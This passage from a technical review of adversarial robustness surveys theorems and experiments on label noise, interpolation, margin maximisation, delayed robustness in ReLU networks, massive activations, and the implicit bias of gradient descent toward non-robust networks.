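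Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this counting argument into a theorem. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $\rho$ together hold a share $c$ of the data, that none is nearly empty, and that each contains only one true class. With on the order of $(N/\eta)\log N$ training examples, every ball is likely to contain a mislabeled example. A classifier of any type that fits all the labels then fails on at least a share $c$ of inputs at a budget of $2\rho$, the greatest distance between two points in the same ball.

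They also tested the idea on a toy problem. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image of a zero and one of a one from MNIST, then flipped some of the labels. They trained a small network on these examples and attacked it with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 64/255. When the pixel noise was strong enough for the network to tell the examples apart and memorise them, adversarial error jumped at levels of label noise where test error was still close to zero. With pixel noise too weak for memorising, the wrong labels did little harm, so the damage came from fitting them.

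The timing also supports this explanation. By iteration 20, the network classified the correctly labelled examples well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. By iteration 160, it had fitted them all, and Sanyal and colleagues found many more adversarial examples. In the network's last hidden layer, most zeros that the attack caused the network to classify as ones were close to training zeros mislabelled as ones.

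### A limit on every interpolating regression

In regression, the label is a number, and nearly every label is slightly wrong because of measurement error or missing information. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) proved a limit that applies to every method that fits such labels closely, including any neural network.

In their setting, each label is $Y_i = f^*(X_i) + \xi_i$, where $f^*$ is the true function and $\xi_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The $n$ inputs are spread over the whole cube $[0,1]^d$, with no part of it empty or overcrowded. An estimator $\hat f$ is $\delta$-interpolating if it misses no training label by more than $\delta$:

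$$\max_{1\le i\le n} |\hat f(X_i) - Y_i| \le \delta.$$

(Here $\delta$ is a tolerance, not a perturbation.) With $\delta = 0$ the fit is exact. The adversarial risk is the average of the largest squared gap between $\hat f(x')$ and $f^*(x)$ over all $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For normally distributed noise, the risk of any $\delta$-interpolating estimator, on the hardest $f^*$ of a given smoothness, is at least a constant times

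$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)} \;+\; n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} \;+\; \int_{[0,1]^d} \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\varepsilon} \big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

The smoothness $\beta$ is larger for functions that vary more gently. The $\varepsilon$ term is the error the attack causes even for someone who knows $f^*$, because $f^*$ changes slightly between $x$ and $x'$. The $n$ term is the usual error from learning from a finite sample, and it shrinks with more data. Every method has both of these errors. The integral is the additional error from interpolation. For each input $x$, it takes the largest noise among the training points within the attacker's reach and counts the part that the estimator has to reproduce. The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero.

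The extra term has a short proof. Suppose $f^*$ is zero everywhere, so the labels are pure noise. The estimator has to be within $\delta$ of $\xi_i$ at $X_i$, so its error there is at least $|\xi_i|-\delta$. The attacker moves $x$ to whichever training point in the ball has the largest error.

Earlier work had shown that, without an attacker, the best interpolating estimator has the same rate of average error, $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, as the best estimator of any kind. One can take an excellent smooth estimator and change its value only at the training points to match the labels. A random new input hits one of those points with probability zero, so the average error stays the same. Peng and Yang use this construction to show that their lower bound is tight, up to constants.

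The size of the extra term depends on $n\varepsilon^d$, which is proportional to the expected number of training points in a ball. Suppose $\delta$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$. When $n\varepsilon^d$ is close to zero, the extra term is about as small as $n\varepsilon^d$. Once $n\varepsilon^d$ reaches a constant, the adversarial risk no longer falls to zero, no matter how much data is added. When $n\varepsilon^d$ exceeds a multiple of $\log n$, the risk grows without limit, like $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$, and eventually an estimator that always outputs zero does better.

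The damage disappears if the tolerance $\delta$ is larger than a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$. The largest of $n$ normal errors is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, or 3.4σ for 300 examples, so an estimator with that much tolerance hardly has to follow the noise.

In simulations with one input, Peng and Yang compared a standard local polynomial fit with a version whose weights become infinite at each training point, which forces it through every label. On one of their test functions, at a budget of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples lowered the standard fit's adversarial error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating version's from 1.233 to 2.246. The average number of training points in a perturbation ball rose from about 4 to about 15.

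### A network that predicts car mileage

Peng and Yang then trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. They used 300 cars for training and 92 for testing, scaled the inputs to lie between 0 and 1, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data. They measured ordinary and adversarial error at every epoch.

Between epoch 30 and epoch 1,000, the median ordinary error on test cars rose 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the median adversarial error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20 and ordinary error at epoch 30, so stopping when ordinary error was lowest would have been slightly too late for the best robustness. The final adversarial error varied a lot, with a reported spread of 1.213.

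A car whose weight and horsepower both change by a tenth of the full range would really have a different mileage, so part of the 1.313 is not error. But the true relationship doesn't change during training, so this can't explain the increase.

With seven inputs instead of two, the adversarial error rose less. Peng and Yang attribute this to dimension, and the expected counts are consistent with that explanation. If the cars were spread evenly, a ball of this size would contain about 12 training cars with two inputs but only 0.004 with seven. However, the experiment also changed the amount of noise, because the additional inputs explain more of the mileage. The network therefore had less noise to fit, which could also be why the error rose less.

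### Empty balls

Images have far more coordinates than the car data, so an attacker's ball may well contain no training images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label in several standard datasets. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, this distance was larger than the usual attack budgets. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) puts the separation at about three to seven times the usual budget, and *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also describes it as several times the budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

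These measurements use the dataset's labels even when they are wrong. A cat labelled "dog" counts as a dog, so it would have appeared as a very close neighbour if it lay inside the ball of a test cat. Such cases are evidently rare, so the row of the table that usually applies to standard image data is the one with no training examples in the ball, where simple counting predicts no damage.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, reached a similar conclusion about their own theorem. They removed the assumption that each ball contains a single class and proved that, with enough data, wrong labels make any interpolating classifier vulnerable. They then estimated how much data "enough" would be for MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, if digits could lie anywhere in the space of possible images. The answer was about $10^{784}$ examples. (Counting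 the balls more carefully gives about $10^{548}$, which is no more practical.)

Any better theorem would need assumptions about the data or the network. Paleka and Sanyal show that on a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can fit an exponentially large training set, including wrong labels, while its adversarial risk tends to zero. The classifier is correct everywhere except at isolated mislabeled training points, and almost no new input is near one of them.

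Yet networks trained on ordinary amounts of mislabelled data become easier to attack. Even the toy experiment with two digits doesn't fit the simple account. At the strongest pixel noise, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than the budget in hundreds of pixels, so the balls there were empty too. Real networks must therefore be making mistakes over much larger regions than the wrong labels require.

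### How one wrong label can do damage far away

The region that a network misclassifies around a wrong label can be narrow where the data lie and wide just beside them. Paleka and Sanyal compare its cross-section to the letter T. They trained a small network on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped and almost no variation in one of the coordinates. Where the data lay, the vulnerable areas were small discs around the mislabeled points. But moving a point by 0.04 along the coordinate that hardly varied could change the network's answer almost everywhere, because the training data did little to constrain its answers in that direction.

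Linear regression has a version of this effect that is easier to calculate. Suppose each input has one useful coordinate, of typical size 1, and a "fingerprint" coordinate that is 1 for that input and 0 for all others. There are 10,000 training examples, and their labels contain noise with standard deviation 0.1. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at the shortest weight vector that fits every label. This vector gives the useful coordinate almost exactly the right weight and stores each label's noise as a weight on that example's fingerprint.

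A new input has a new fingerprint, on which the weight is zero, so ordinary error is tiny. But the 10,000 stored errors together form a weight vector of length $0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$. An attacker who can change the input by an L2 distance of 0.5 can move it along that vector and shift the prediction by 5, without changing the useful coordinate. A random change of the same length would typically shift the prediction by 0.05 or less.

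This damage comes late in training. The weight on the useful coordinate settles about 10,000 times faster than the weights on the fingerprints, because every example helps train it, while only one example trains each fingerprint weight. Stopping early would avoid nearly all the vulnerability and keep nearly all the accuracy.

Hao and Zhang (2024) proved the general result in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. For a linear estimator $\hat\theta$ and a fixed L2 budget $\varepsilon$, adversarial risk is at least the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|_2^2$, and at most twice that sum. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, and with noise that isn't too small, the shortest weight vector that fits every training label has an ordinary risk that tends to zero as data accumulate. Its length tends to infinity, so its adversarial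 risk does too. Under further conditions, ridge regularization, which penalises long weight vectors, cannot keep adversarial risk bounded without slowing the fall in ordinary risk.

They extend the vulnerability result to two-layer networks so wide that their weights hardly move during training, unlike those of many practical networks. The result also concerns ordinary training, whereas Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible adversarial risk if the perturbations are moderate.

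### Mistakes that people make

Random label flips are a poor model of human error. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 images labeled by a majority vote of three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong. After fitting every label, the network was almost as robust to PGD attacks as one trained on the original labels. Random mistakes at the same rate were clearly more harmful. On CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the human labels were wrong, human mistakes again did less harm than random ones.

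They attribute this to people mislabelling unusual images, which have few similar images around them that a wrong label could put at risk. In support, they found that the mislabelled images had higher memorisation scores, meaning that a network was unlikely to get them right unless it had trained on them.

The original datasets contain wrong labels too. Sanyal and colleagues found several in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 among the training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified, but this doesn't show how common wrong labels are. If mistakes on 9% of the labels barely matter, the few in the original CIFAR-10 are unlikely to explain the decline that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw on that dataset.

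### Harm from clean labels

Fitting every training label exactly, called interpolation, can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with more coordinates than examples, and allows only attacks that leave the true answer unchanged. The data don't determine all the weights, so the smallest-norm interpolating solution puts some weight on irrelevant directions. Ridge regularization shrinks this weight, but also shrinks some of the useful weight. The combined effect doesn't lower ordinary error, but it can lower adversarial error.

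The benefit of regularization can be small. With twice as many coordinates as examples, a true weight vector of length 1 and an L2 budget of 0.4, their formula gives an adversarial risk of 0.766 for interpolation and 0.746 for the best ridge penalty. This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's description of the noiseless interpolator as robust. Without noise, the interpolator's weight vector is never longer than the true one, so its adversarial risk stays bounded, although a regularized solution can have lower risk.

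Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with one hidden layer trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s. They first removed every image that took any of three networks more than 100 epochs to fit, which should have removed most wrong labels. Stopping early still gave noticeably higher robust accuracy than training to convergence. In a separate simulation with adversarially trained logistic regression, flipping enough training labels lowered the robust error because the classifier could no longer fit them all.

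Cleaning the labels is not enough to make a network robust, as Sanyal and colleagues argue. They trained one network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the broader groups that contain them, then compared how well both identified the broader group when the images were attacked. The network trained on detailed labels was more robust at every attack strength they tried. They suggest that detailed labels lead a network to learn more meaningful features, while with broad labels it learns simple boundaries that pass too close to the data.

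## The case that longer training builds robustness

A network's decision boundary can keep moving after the network classifies every training example correctly. Researchers who favour longer training argue that the boundary tends to move away from the data. They cite a theorem about the direction in which a deep network's weights grow, and experiments in which robustness appears long after accuracy has levelled off.

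### A margin theorem for deep networks

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers linear classifiers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended it to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights $\theta$ by some $c > 0$ multiplies every logit by a fixed power of $c$:

$$z(c\,\theta;\, x) = c^{D}\, z(\theta;\, x).$$

Many common designs qualify if they have no bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Examples include fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For these networks, $D$ is the number of layers.

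The normalised margin is

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i \big(z_{y_i}(x_i) - \max_{j \neq y_i} z_j(x_i)\big)}{\|\theta\|_2^{D}}.$$

The numerator of the normalised margin is the smallest gap in the training set between the correct logit and the largest incorrect logit. Although it is called a margin, this is a difference between scores, not a distance between inputs. Scaling up the weights multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the normalised margin changes only when the weights change direction.

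It can dip briefly during training, so Lyu and Li work with a smoothed version. If $S$ is the sum of the cross-entropy losses over the training set, then

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{-\log(e^{S}-1)}{\|\theta\|_2^{D}},$$

where the numerator is the logit lead at which a single example would have a loss of $S$. Once $S$ is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, every training answer is right. From then on, the theorem says, $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases. The loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\bar\gamma$ approach the same value.

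The proof splits the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. With $\hat\theta$ for the direction of the weights,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \;\ge\; D\,\Big\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big\|_2^2 \Big/ \frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the weights turn. Any change of direction therefore increases the smoothed margin.

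For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For steps of ordinary size, it requires a smooth network, which rules out ReLU. The result is also weaker than the linear theorem, because the weights approach a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not be the maximum. Theorists have since proved that networks at such points can still be easy to fool.

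### From scores to distances

Under the Lipschitz guarantee, an input's L2 margin is at least its normalised score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant of that gap. Longer training raises the smallest normalised gap in the training set, so the smallest guaranteed L2 margin rises too, unless the Lipschitz constant grows as fast.

Lyu and Li tested the prediction on MNIST with a four-layer convolutional network. Gradients shrink along with the loss, which makes ordinary training very slow at this stage, so they used a loss-based learning rate that grows as the loss falls. They also had to rewrite the loss calculation to handle extremely small numbers. They saved the network at five points:

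| Epoch | Average training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.001180 | 99.1% |

All five versions classified every training image correctly. Lyu and Li attacked them with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest L2 change to an image that alters the network's answer. On training images, robust accuracy rose steadily from epoch 38 to epoch 935. On test images, it also rose for L2 budgets above about 0.2, but the five versions were almost indistinguishable at smaller budgets. The order of the robust accuracy curves stayed the same when Lyu and Li varied the attack's settings.

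This is good evidence that longer training can build L2 robustness. It also goes further than the theorem, which concerns only the training example with the smallest gap, whereas robust accuracy counts all of them. Test accuracy fell slightly during the run, so an engineer watching it would have had no reason to continue training.

The gains from longer training diminish, however. Between epochs 935 and 10,000 the normalised margin grew about two and a half times, but robust accuracy improved little, and at some budgets not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that the Lipschitz constant may have been changing as well.

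The gain would also be hard to get by continuing an ordinary run. After 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin had reached only about 0.00018, which the loss-based schedule passed before epoch 935. By epoch 107 of the loss-based run, standard 32-bit software would have rounded the loss on every training image to zero. Lyu and Li also saw the normalised margin rise on CIFAR-10, but they measured robustness only on MNIST and only under the L2 norm.

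### Robustness that arrives late

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* reported a similar trend across several datasets and networks. For each combination of dataset and network, the paper used DeepFool, another method that looks for the smallest successful change, to attack 100 test images. The change needed to fool the network was larger at the end of training than when training error first reached zero, and most of the total improvement came after that point. The median gain in the paper's robustness measure was 0.0252 and the mean gain was 0.2452, about ten times larger, which implies that a few combinations gained a lot and most gained little.

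They connect the gain to neural collapse, in which a network's last-layer features for all images of a class converge towards a single point. The connection is doubtful. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) found that one common method of training on attacked images produces strong collapse while another, TRADES, produces none, so a network can evidently become robust without collapsing.

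The boldest claim for longer training comes from work on grokking, a jump in held-out accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) attacked test images with PGD throughout training and recorded how many the network still classified correctly. They found that robustness can also emerge late, even when held-out accuracy rises early, and called this delayed robustness.

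Their main example is ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, which they trained on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched clean accuracy by 200,000. They also saw late gains in smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet-18 on Imagenette (ten easy classes from ImageNet), and in a fully connected network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits.

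The attacks had L-infinity budgets from 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, up to 0.20. Matching clean accuracy at even the smallest budget would be remarkable, because networks trained to resist such attacks usually still lose a good deal of accuracy under them. But the attack was not strong. Except on MNIST, PGD took ten steps of 0.0156, or 0.156 in total, so an attack that starts from the original image cannot reach the edge of the two largest budgets. Gradient masking could also have made the networks look more robust than they were, although in a separate run robustness to AutoAttack also rose late, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

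Batch normalisation prevented or delayed the effect. This common component rescales each neuron's input using its average and spread over a batch of examples. When Humayun and colleagues added it to the CIFAR-10 convolutional network and changed nothing else, late robustness did not appear. In ResNet-18, late robustness either did not appear or came much later. They had left batch normalisation out of all their main experiments for this reason, yet they say nearly all high-performing networks have it. The standard ResNet-18 does too, so their main result applies to a modified version of that network.

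Robustness came earlier with larger batches, wider or deeper networks, and 60,000 MNIST digits instead of 1,000. It came later when the network had to memorise more digits with random labels. This fits the view that memorising wrong labels works against robustness.

### Counting the pieces near an input

Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness through the geometry of ReLU networks. Each neuron is either on or off. While no neuron switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so the network consists of a huge number of linear pieces joined along the surfaces where neurons switch.

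Local complexity measures how many pieces meet near an input. To estimate it, Humayun and colleagues pick 25 perpendicular directions at random and step a small distance, usually 0.005, both ways along each. They pass the resulting 50 points through the network and count the neurons that are on for some points and off for others.

During training, this count typically falls, rises until the network has fitted its training data, and then falls again. During the second fall, the surfaces move away from the data and gather around the decision boundary, a process called region migration. The network becomes smoother around each example and changes more sharply between classes. Robustness rises during this phase, though not always steadily. In one MNIST run, the rise came in repeated peaks.

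The explanation also accounts for the effect of batch normalisation. Subtracting a neuron's average input places the neuron's switching surface in the middle of the data, and region migration would have to move it away from there. In a ResNet-18 trained with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising.

Low local complexity doesn't guarantee robustness, though. A linear classifier has only one piece, so its local complexity is always zero, yet the linear example with 101 coordinates lost all its robustness at an L-infinity budget of 0.2. Within a single piece, the distance to the decision boundary is the gap between the logits divided by the slope of that gap, and local complexity doesn't measure the gap or its slope.

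Local complexity is also measured in a neighbourhood much smaller than the attack's range. Even at the smallest budget, an attack can move a CIFAR-10 image more than 300 times as far, in L2, as the steps used to measure local complexity. So an input's neighbourhood can be smooth even when an adversarial example lies well within the budget. Humayun and colleagues don't know why the migration happens so late, and they don't offer a theory of it.

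### A replication on digits and a failure on CIFAR-10

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, repeated the MNIST experiment independently. They trained a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity fell and robustness rose, as Humayun and colleagues had found.

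Patel and Montúfar also supply part of the missing theory. Their version of local complexity, which averages over small random shifts in the neurons' biases, limits the size of the network's average input gradient. The limit loosens if later layers magnify changes more strongly, so a fall in local complexity doesn't always force the gradient down. They also found runs in which the relationship was more complicated.

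Their argument that small gradients lead to robustness has a gap. They prove that a small enough average gradient rules out adversarial examples near a point, but only for a network with a single input number. For networks with more inputs, they argue that small gradients make it harder for attacks such as PGD to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking works the same way, so the adversarial examples might still exist.

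A later experiment on CIFAR-10 had the opposite result. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), a group that includes all three of the original paper's authors, trained a network with six convolutional layers, no biases and no batch normalisation. They trained it with weight decay for 36,000 steps on 1,024 images and tested it with AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, about half the smallest budget in the earlier work. Robustness declined as training continued, and improved only when they added a penalty on the network's input slopes.

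They attribute the decline to those slopes. In their theory, a network that minimises its loss while keeping its slopes below a fixed limit ends up with slopes that line up with the training inputs, and this arrangement resists L2 attacks best under certain conditions. Standard training sets no such limit. Weight decay limits the slopes only indirectly, and it didn't prevent the decline in this run.

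This result is strong evidence against the "always" in the 2024 title, because the attack was stronger and the budget smaller. But Walker and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment exactly. They used squared error instead of cross-entropy, so Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't apply to their network, and they used a small share of the CIFAR-10 training images. On MNIST, less data delayed the onset of robustness, so the network might have recovered after 36,000 steps. Still, the ResNet-18 had started to improve by step 10,000.

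The evidence on weight decay is also mixed. Humayun and colleagues found that a large increase in weight decay delayed robustness on MNIST, while Patel and Montúfar found that networks with more weight decay usually had lower local complexity.

### A few very large activations

Large language models often contain massive activations, a few internal values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found them in image networks too and proposed that they cause region migration.

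The argument concerns the distance between a layer's input and the surface where a neuron switches. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, that surface is $w^\top x + b = 0$, and its distance from an input $x$ is $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|_2$. Suppose that one value in $x$ is $a$ and the others form a vector of length 1. Let the neuron have no bias, a weight of 0.5 on $a$, and a weight vector of length 1 on the other values. Then $w^\top x$ lies between $0.5a - 1$ and $0.5a + 1$. The input could be on the surface at $a = 2$, but at $a = 100$ it is at least 43.8 away.

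Many modern networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A large value that appears early can therefore pass through the later layers and push the input away from those layers' switching surfaces too. In networks without these connections, the large values faded from layer to layer.

Fahradyan and colleagues prove that if an activation is large enough, no surface passes through a neighbourhood of the input. The proof assumes that every neuron puts enough weight on that activation, and the activation size required can grow exponentially with depth. The proof also doesn't cover attention and normalisation layers, which are standard in transformers, the design behind most language models.

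In the experiments, the largest activations grew as local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. This happened in a residual network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation and a small vision transformer (ViT Tiny) on CIFAR-10, a larger vision transformer on Imagenette, and a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The transformers kept layer normalisation, so it doesn't prevent the effect. Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack, with ten steps and five restarts for each gradient-based attack. AutoAttack is a better test than PGD alone, although ten steps is short.

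The budgets were very small, at 0.03 on MNIST and 0.0025 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The second figure is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and a twelfth of the smallest budget Humayun and colleagues used. Results from the stronger attack therefore confirm that a ResNet-18 gains some robustness late in training, but not that it gains nearly as much as was reported in 2024.

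Fahradyan and colleagues tested for cause and effect by setting the largest activations in trained networks to zero and comparing the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were originally correct.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
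|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Shakespeare model | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The large activations matter, and removing them raises local complexity as the theory predicts. But the random control is weak. Most activations are small, so setting a few to zero at random barely disturbs the network, whereas removing the largest also damages its accuracy on unmodified inputs. An equally large disturbance elsewhere in the network would have been a fairer comparison. The intact networks weren't very robust either. Attacks changed ViT Tiny's answer on about 60% of images and more than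 93% of Pythia 160M's predictions.

Pythia is a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In the version with 1.4 billion weights, large activations appeared at about the time that local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. This happened earlier in training than in the smaller networks, and Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger dataset. The early timing makes this weaker evidence for *delayed* robustness, because some of the rise in accuracy under attack could come from the model still learning to predict the next token.

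The attacks on language models also changed the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, rather than the input text. For Pythia 160M, the attack could shift each number by at most 0.001. Someone typing a prompt can't make such a change, because they can only choose tokens, and each token has a fixed embedding.

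## When gradient descent finds a robust network and when it does not

Longer training enlarges the margin in Lyu and Li's theorem, which measures the network's scores relative to the size of its weights. Theorists have worked out cases where longer training also increases the distance from each input to the decision boundary and cases where it does not, depending on the data, the type of neuron and the norm used to measure the attacker's changes to the input.

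### A margin in the weights and a distance between inputs

To enlarge the margin in the weights is to look for the smallest weights that still give every training example a clear score. For a two-class network $N_\theta$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

By Lyu and Li's theorem, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of this problem, where no small change to the weights gives a first-order improvement. In a linear classifier without a bias term, an example with a score of 1 is exactly $1/\|w\|_2$ from the boundary in L2 distance, so smaller weights put it farther away. A network with a hidden layer has no such formula, because an attacker can switch neurons on and off.

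*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the two margins disagree. Take 3,072 training inputs, each with 3,072 coordinates. Input $i$ is $\sqrt{3072}$ (about 55.4) at coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. Half the inputs are labeled positive and half negative.

One network that classifies the training examples has a neuron for each example, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off until its coordinate passes half of 55.4. A second network has the same neurons without the biases, so each responds to any positive value. A third has only two neurons, one that adds up the coordinates belonging to positive examples and one that adds up the rest. All three give every training example a score of exactly 1 in favour of the right class.

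| Network | Squared length of the weights | L2 margin | L-infinity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 6,148 | at least 27.7 | at least 27.7 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 111 | 1.41 | 0.036 |
| Two neurons, no biases | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.018 |

(Scaling up a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weight by the same factor changes nothing in the output, so the table gives the smallest length for each network.)

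The margin problem favours small weights, so it ranks the three networks in the opposite order to their robustness. The biases that protect the first network require larger weights. The two-neuron network lacks these biases, so when an attacker lowers every positive coordinate and raises every negative one by 0.018, it adds up all 3,072 changes.

### Training inputs that are nearly perpendicular

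Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens for a class of datasets. They consider two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. Every input has length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning the inner product between any two is small compared with $d$.

A robust network exists for such data. If no inner product between two different examples exceeds $cd$ in absolute value, for some $c$ below 1, a network with one neuron per example classifies the whole training set correctly, and no L2 change shorter than $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$ to an example changes any of these classifications. No network could improve on this distance by more than a constant factor, because the inputs are at most $2\sqrt d$ apart.

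Gradient flow doesn't find the robust network. Let $p$ be the largest absolute inner product between two different training examples, and suppose that there are $m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$ examples, with both labels well represented. Then at every stationary point of the margin problem, there is a single vector $z$, of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$, that makes the network misclassify every training example when it is subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. If $p$ stays bounded as $d$ grows, $m can be proportional to $d$, and the length of $z$ then stays bounded too. For points drawn at random from the sphere, the theorem covers up to about $\sqrt d$ examples and, at that number, gives a length of about $d^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithms. At $d = 3{,}072$, $d^{1/4}$ is about 7.4 and $\sqrt d$ is about 55, before constants.

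The proof starts from what a stationary point looks like. Neuron $j$, with outgoing weight $v_j$, must have incoming weights of the form

$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \sigma'_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ switches the neuron on and 0 if it leaves it off (and anything between at the threshold). Each neuron is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. The attack direction is $\sum_i y_i x_i$. Since the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of this direction with $w_j$ has the same sign as $v_j$. Moving a positive example the opposite way lowers the input to every neuron that votes "positive" and raises the input to every neuron that votes "negative".

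Some of the negative neurons may be off at first, so raising their input has no immediate effect on the output. The proof therefore splits the attack into two parts. The first brings every negative neuron up to its threshold, and the second takes the output from 1 to −1. The proof also shows that every training example has a score of exactly 1, so none starts with a larger margin than the others.

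Vardi and colleagues ran experiments on random points with random labels, using up to $d^{1.5}$ examples for $d$ between 100 and 1,000, well past the theorem's limit on dataset size. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest, and a single vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the network's answer on all of those. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

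This does not contradict the gain in robustness that Lyu and Li measured on MNIST. MNIST images are far from orthogonal, because digits of the same kind resemble each other. Lyu and Li also compared a network with its own earlier versions, whereas Vardi and colleagues compare the trained network with the most robust network that exists, and a network can become more robust throughout training yet still end up far less robust than it could have been.

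### Accurate on new data and still fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the data form $k$ clusters, so its theorem is no longer limited to attacks on training examples or to training sets with fewer examples than coordinates. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, each cluster has one label, and the examples scatter randomly around the centres. The training set needs at least $k \ln^2 d$ examples, roughly enough to sample every cluster, but it can be very large.

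With high probability, every stationary point of the margin problem then classifies almost all new examples correctly. This holds even for networks with far more weights than examples, so there is no harmful overfitting. But adding a vector of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$ to the input changes the answer on almost all of those new examples. A two-layer network with one neuron per cluster would be just as accurate and would withstand any change of length up to $\sqrt d/8$. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example would also be as accurate and would withstand changes of that length, up to a constant factor.

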